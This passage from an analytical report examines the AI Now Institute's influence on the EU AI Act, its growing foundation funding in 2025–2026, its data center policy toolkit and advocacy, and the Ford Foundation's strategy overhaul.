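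| Make developers answer for data and design | Largely met. They must document training and testing and publish a summary of the training data |
| Allow no escape by disclaimer | Largely met. A disclaimer does not cancel the duties on models, but it can free the maker of an AI system from helping a firm that turns the system to a high-risk use |
| Avoid narrow tests and consult widely | Partly met. Independent experts wrote a code of practice with input from companies and civil society |

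The loss on the definition matters because Gebru and colleagues wanted the law to cover more ordinary systems as well, such as statistical models that a government could adapt to allocate welfare benefits. They also made no separate proposal for open-source models, as Open Future's *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023) pointed out, and the Act exempts many of those models from some of the documentation requirements.

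AI Now deserves little credit for the basic decision to cover general-purpose AI. Tech Policy Press' *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk* notes that the Council had added language on it the year before the brief. In a separate brief, the Mozilla Foundation called the original draft a "major loophole". ALLAI's *General Purpose AI & Foundation Models* and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Trilogues* (2023) also argued against leaving such systems out. Kak and Myers West had cited the Future of Life Institute's call to pause large AI experiments as an example of the anxiety that feeds the hype. ChatGPT's success probably influenced lawmakers more than any of these papers.

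The brief is more likely to have influenced the law on the disclaimer, because it objected to a specific clause and the final law dropped the general exemption. Lawmakers may have acted on the brief's objection, but the change doesn't show whose objection persuaded them.

Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Governing General Purpose AI* credits the Act with putting "direct rules" for these models in place. The rules mainly cover documentation and risk, and do not address the ownership of data and computing power. AI Now therefore gained most in Europe on the kind of transparency that its 2023 report had ranked below structural change. The duties on developers took effect in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could fine developers from August 2026, and models on the market before the duties began had until August 2027 to comply.

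## Direct grants, pooled money and data centers, 2025 to December 2026

AI Now became a charity in June 2025, so it can sign grant agreements itself and no longer needs a fiscal sponsor, which would usually keep a percentage of each grant. It also has to file its own yearly tax return, so its total income should become public for the first time.

Its known funding grew sharply at about the same time.

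| Funder | Date | Amount | Recipient | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacArthur | 2025 | $300,000 | Aspiration, for AI Now | Flexible support for one year |
| Ford | November 2025 | $367,500 | AI Now Institute Inc | General support for one year |
| MacArthur | February 2026 | $2,000,000 | AI Now | Work on national security and AI |
| Humanity AI | May 2026 | $500,000 | AI Now | Policy research on AI's impacts on labor, climate and government |

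These four grants total almost $3.2 million, about twice what Ford has given AI Now since 2017. Ford's direct grant is about 12% of that total. Its share of AI Now's income in these years is probably lower, because other foundations may have given money without announcing it.

### MacArthur becomes the largest known funder

The 2025 grant was apparently the MacArthur Foundation's first to AI Now since 2019. The foundation's *Aspiration*, a list of grants to the sponsor, describes the grant as flexible support while AI Now built up its work on "AI, national security, and geopolitics".

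The $2 million grant followed within about a year. The MacArthur Foundation announced it as part of $10 million in aligned grants, which it makes from its own budget in support of Humanity AI. AI Now received as much as the Brookings Institution and the London School of Economics, and four times as much as Data & Society. MacArthur described another grantee, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, as a project of its fiscal sponsor but named no sponsor for AI Now, so the money most likely went directly to the new charity.

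MacArthur had already given $1.59 million between 2016 and 2019 for the institute, its founding symposia and its workshops. The two new grants, of $300,000 and $2 million, raise its total to $3.89 million, about 2.4 times Ford's $1,612,500. This total assumes that the $2 million does not include the earlier $300,000. The two grants could overlap, since both concern national security, but they differ in size, year and recipient. Even if they do overlap, MacArthur's total would be about $3.6 million.

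Most of the gap between MacArthur and Ford has opened since the start of 2025. Before then, MacArthur had given $1.59 million and Ford $1.245 million. MacArthur has not said how many years its $2 million is meant to last, but even over five years it would come to $400,000 a year, slightly more than Ford's current rate.

The totals overstate MacArthur's importance to the rest of the institute's work, because MacArthur's $2 million is only for national security. A dollar of Ford's general support is probably more useful if AI Now wants to hire someone to work on data centers or wages.

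### Why the Humanity AI grant is not a Ford grant

Humanity AI is a $500 million, five-year initiative of ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Omidyar Network. The MacArthur Foundation explained at the launch that each foundation makes aligned grants from its own budget, and that the initiative also makes grants from a pooled fund, which Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages as fiscal sponsor. AI Now's $500,000 came from the pooled fund.

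Once the foundations pool their money, nobody can trace one foundation's dollars to a particular grantee. If each of the ten founders counted the whole grant as its own, AI Now would seem to have received $5 million.

Ford's share of the AI Now grant could be estimated from its contribution to the pool, but MacArthur did not say how much any foundation contributed when it launched the initiative, and neither did Ford when it announced the grants. If the ten founders split the grant equally, Ford's share would be $50,000, which would raise its total since 2017 by about 3%. The founders differ greatly in size, however, so there is no particular reason to expect an equal split. Even if Ford had paid for the entire grant, its total would be about $2.1 million, still far below MacArthur's.

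By May 2026, Humanity AI had announced a little over $18 million in pooled grants, less than 4% of the $500 million promised for the initiative. Of that $18 million, $10 million was for an open call that had not yet begun. Most of the promised money will presumably be aligned grants.

Ford's own $367,500 grant may be one of Humanity AI's aligned grants. This is a guess from the timing: the founders planned to begin aligned grantmaking as early as autumn 2025, and Ford approved the grant that November. The description in Ford's database does not mention Humanity AI. If the guess is right, the $367,500 is part of the $500 million that the foundations have promised, and adding the two would count it twice.

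The fund does not seem to favor one side of the debate over corporate influence. It also gave $500,000 to the Partnership on AI, the industry-founded group that Rodrigo Ochigame had accused of weakening opposition to pretrial algorithms.

### From computing power to data centers

AI Now's main report of 2025, *Artificial Power*, argued, as its 2023 report had, that a few companies use AI to entrench their control over the economy. In 2026 the institute turned to data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, because this control depends on them. The largest, known as hyperscale centers, mostly serve a handful of technology companies.

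The AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit*, published on April 1, 2026, is a guide for local organizers and officials who want to stop, slow or restrict data center construction. AI Now argues that hyperscale centers use up scarce water and other resources, pollute their surroundings, raise electricity bills, take tax money away from other needs, and bring less economic growth than developers promise. It wrote the guide mainly for places that have no data center yet or that want to strengthen existing rules before the next proposal arrives.

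The institute sorts its recommendations by level of government, which matters because American cities and states have different powers:

- **Cities and counties** control land use. They can write zoning rules that keep data centers out of certain areas, attach conditions to a permit, or pass a moratorium, which suspends approvals for a period.
- **States** regulate electricity rates, issue most air pollution permits and grant many of the tax breaks that attract developers. They can also pass a moratorium of their own.

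For each problem, AI Now sets out the strongest measure it can find, which it calls the "North Star", and then weaker protections for places where law or politics rules that measure out. It also collects policies that governments have passed or proposed and rates them very strong, strong or weak. Where it found no strong example, it asked experts and community advocates what the target should be. Towns are meant to choose from these options and check each one against their state's law.

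The rules on water, energy and air quality can reduce the damage from a data center that a town accepts, or keep out one that it does not want. A limit on water use, for example, might be too low for any large center to meet. AI Now is honest about this second use, but that carries a legal risk, because a developer could argue in court that a rule presented as an environmental limit was really a ban.

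It is less clear that stopping data centers would reduce concentrated tech power, the problem Ford's grant describes. Under a moratorium, companies would keep the data centers they already own, and that capacity would become more valuable because nobody could add to it. A new competitor would have to rent from them, the dependence Kak and Myers West criticized in 2023. But the largest companies are also behind much of the new construction, so a halt would slow their expansion too. The toolkit's case is stronger on water, pollution and electricity bills, where a town can see the harm for itself, than on competition.

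Ford's general support was active when the toolkit came out and may well have paid for some of this work, though AI Now does not say which funds it used. MacArthur's $2 million was for national security, and the Humanity AI grant came a month after the toolkit.

### Hearings, an assembly and the question of uptake

AI Now gave little formal testimony in these years. Its *Policy Brief* archive lists one appearance before Congress in 2026, by senior fellow Katie Wells at the House Subcommittee on Workforce Protections in June. Wells has worked on an AI Now report about app-based hiring of nurses, so her testimony was probably about labor, not data centers. The previous appearance was in July 2024, when Kak spoke to the Senate about AI and privacy.

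The most recent city council testimony in the archive is from October 2025, more than five months before the toolkit came out. Alli Finn, who leads AI Now's partnerships and strategy, spoke to the Philadelphia City Council's technology committee. All of these hearings count as access.

On October 19, 2026, the institute and the media organisation More Perfect Union held a "People's AI Assembly" in New York. Mayor Zohran Mamdani spoke there, as did Lina Khan, whom AI Now's leaders had advised at the Federal Trade Commission. According to coverage collected in AI Now Institute's *Press*, Mamdani backed a major expansion of New York's data center moratorium.

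This is good evidence that AI Now had access to Mamdani, but not that he took its advice. His position agrees with the toolkit's general aim, but New York already had a moratorium to expand, and he could have reached that view without reading the toolkit. He spoke at AI Now's event, but the coverage does not show that AI Now gave him a proposal.

No moratorium or ordinance is known to have drawn on the toolkit. AI Now would have good reason to publicize one, but none appears on its press list for October and early November 2026. Some small towns may have used the toolkit without saying so. Similar wording in an ordinance would not prove this, because AI Now built the toolkit partly from existing policies and the town could have copied those instead.

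The timing also makes a large effect on the wider movement less likely. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) cites figures from Data Center Watch, a research firm that tracks disputes over data centers. Local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, about as many projects as in all of 2025. This was before April 1, so the toolkit did not start the opposition, though it may have helped people who were already organizing.

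### The federal bill

Congress can pre-empt state and local law by passing a federal statute that overrides any conflicting state or local rule. In *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, published on November 13, the AI Now Institute (2026) warned Congress that a pending bill would pre-empt state and local data center policy.

AI Now objects that the bill is a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry, that it would take away the few powers local, state and Tribal authorities have over large technology companies, and that it would speed up data center construction in return for only token protection for electricity customers. The second objection matters most for AI Now's own work, because a broad federal override would make much of the toolkit useless.

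The institute also argues that voters had rejected the AI buildout in the midterm elections the week before and had elected supporters of moratoria. But midterm voters choose between candidates on many issues at once, so the results are weak evidence of what voters think about any one issue.

The statement is an attempt to influence a vote. US tax law does not let private foundations earmark grants for lobbying, but they may give general support to a charity that does some, which is why such support matters to a group like AI Now. Ford's last known grant, however, had ended two weeks earlier.

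### Who pays for opposition to data centers

Supporters of the industry say that outside money is behind the local protests. Washington Free Beacon's *Foreign Donors Fuel US Data Center Opposition, Records Show* makes the most detailed version of the charge. The conservative news site looked at groups that signed a letter in December 2025 asking Congress to support a national moratorium. It found that five foreign donors had given signatories nearly $40 million:

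- The Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss gave almost $14 million to four groups, including the Sierra Club and Greenpeace USA.
- The Oak Foundation gave about $18 million to four groups, including the climate organisation 350.org.
- The KR Foundation of Denmark, the Quadrature Climate Foundation and the British investor Chris Hohn gave most of the rest, about $7 million together.

The Free Beacon does not name Ford or AI Now. Nor would its charge fit Ford or MacArthur, which are both American foundations.

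Senior Republicans have gone further. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said in May 2026 that the opposition was "not organic or local" and blamed foreign money that had moved from climate campaigns. House Energy and Commerce Committee chair Brett Guthrie suggested that China had a motive to turn Americans against data centers. The Free Beacon adds that Chinese state media have run stories linking American data centers to rising electricity prices. A motive and some sympathetic coverage are weak evidence that China caused protests in American towns.

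The Wyss Foundation replied that it "was not involved" in the letter and that its grants to the groups were "unrelated". The other donors and the groups did not respond to the Free Beacon. The figures fit the Wyss Foundation's answer fairly well, because they count everything a donor gave to a group, for any purpose, and not what the group spent on data centers. Large environmental groups have many donors and many campaigns, so the $40 million is little evidence of who paid for this campaign. The Free Beacon does not report whether the residents who blocked particular projects had received any of the money, which would be a better test.

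Brookings argues instead that local anger drives the disputes and that data centers have become a target for wider worries about AI and jobs. It also notes that Leading the Future, a political committee that supports pro-AI candidates, began with $140 million, including a reported $50 million each from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. That is more than three times the Free Beacon's total, although election spending and general grants to charities are hard to compare. Brookings has some stake in the dispute, since it received $2 million for its own AI work in the same round of MacArthur grants as AI Now.

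A domestic version of the charge would apply to AI Now, a New York institute that uses foundation money to write policies for towns elsewhere and openly wants to stop construction. Whether that is improper depends on whether one thinks towns should get such help. Developers bring their own lawyers and consultants, and a council still has to approve anything it takes from the toolkit. But residents who want to know where a proposed ordinance came from can fairly ask who paid for the template.

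### Ford's overhaul

On October 22, 2026, the Ford Foundation announced its largest change of strategy since 2015, when it made inequality its central theme. Heather Gerken, a constitutional lawyer who had become president less than a year before, now wants it to concentrate on what a democracy needs in order to function. Lake (2026), in *The $18 billion Ford Foundation is getting its biggest overhaul since 2015*, lists seven funding areas:

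1. Democratic governance and the rule of law
2. Inclusive economies
3. Information as a public good
4. Safety and justice
5. Gender equality
6. Global cooperation
7. Racial justice

None of them has technology in its name. Until now Ford has had a Technology and Society program, and its *U.S. and International Strategy* described Ford as one of the few private foundations to focus on the subject. Pollard (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *The Ford Foundation, one of the world's largest grantmakers*, that Ford will eventually close some programs. Ford would not say which of its more than 2,300 grantees will lose funding. Nick Turner, who oversees its programs, said it was "too early to say".

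AI Now's work could fit under several of the new headings. *The Ford Foundation and Its President Heather Gerken Answer America’s Call* (Luttig, 2026) describes "information as a public good", the heading that sounds closest to technology, as support for a media environment that strengthens democracy. Misinformation and the decline of local news fit that description better than data centers do. Research on corporate power would probably belong under "inclusive economies", since Ford filed its 2022 grant to AI Now partly under "fair economies".

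In November the Ford Foundation promised to spend at least half of its yearly program budget on general operating support lasting three to five years. From 2028 it will also spend 5% of that budget on strengthening grantees as organisations, for example through legal support or digital security.

The promise may not change much for Ford. Devex reported that more than 80% of its grants were already flexible and multiyear, though that figure is probably based on a looser definition. The promise could make a considerable difference to AI Now, because none of Ford's core support grants to the institute has lasted three years, and the latest lasted only one. At the rate of that grant, a five-year award would be worth about $1.8 million, more than Ford has given AI Now in total so far.

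Ford expects to award about $700 million in 2027, roughly 9% less than it approved in 2025, although a spokesperson said the figure could rise. If grants become larger and longer while the budget stays flat, Ford will have to support fewer groups at a time.

AI Now's last known Ford grant ran out in the month of the announcement. In January 2027 Ford will move its staff into three temporary units that manage existing grants and prepare new ones. It will publish the strategies for the seven areas in stages over the rest of the year. AI Now may therefore have to seek a renewal before Ford has decided which program, if any, will fund research on technology companies.
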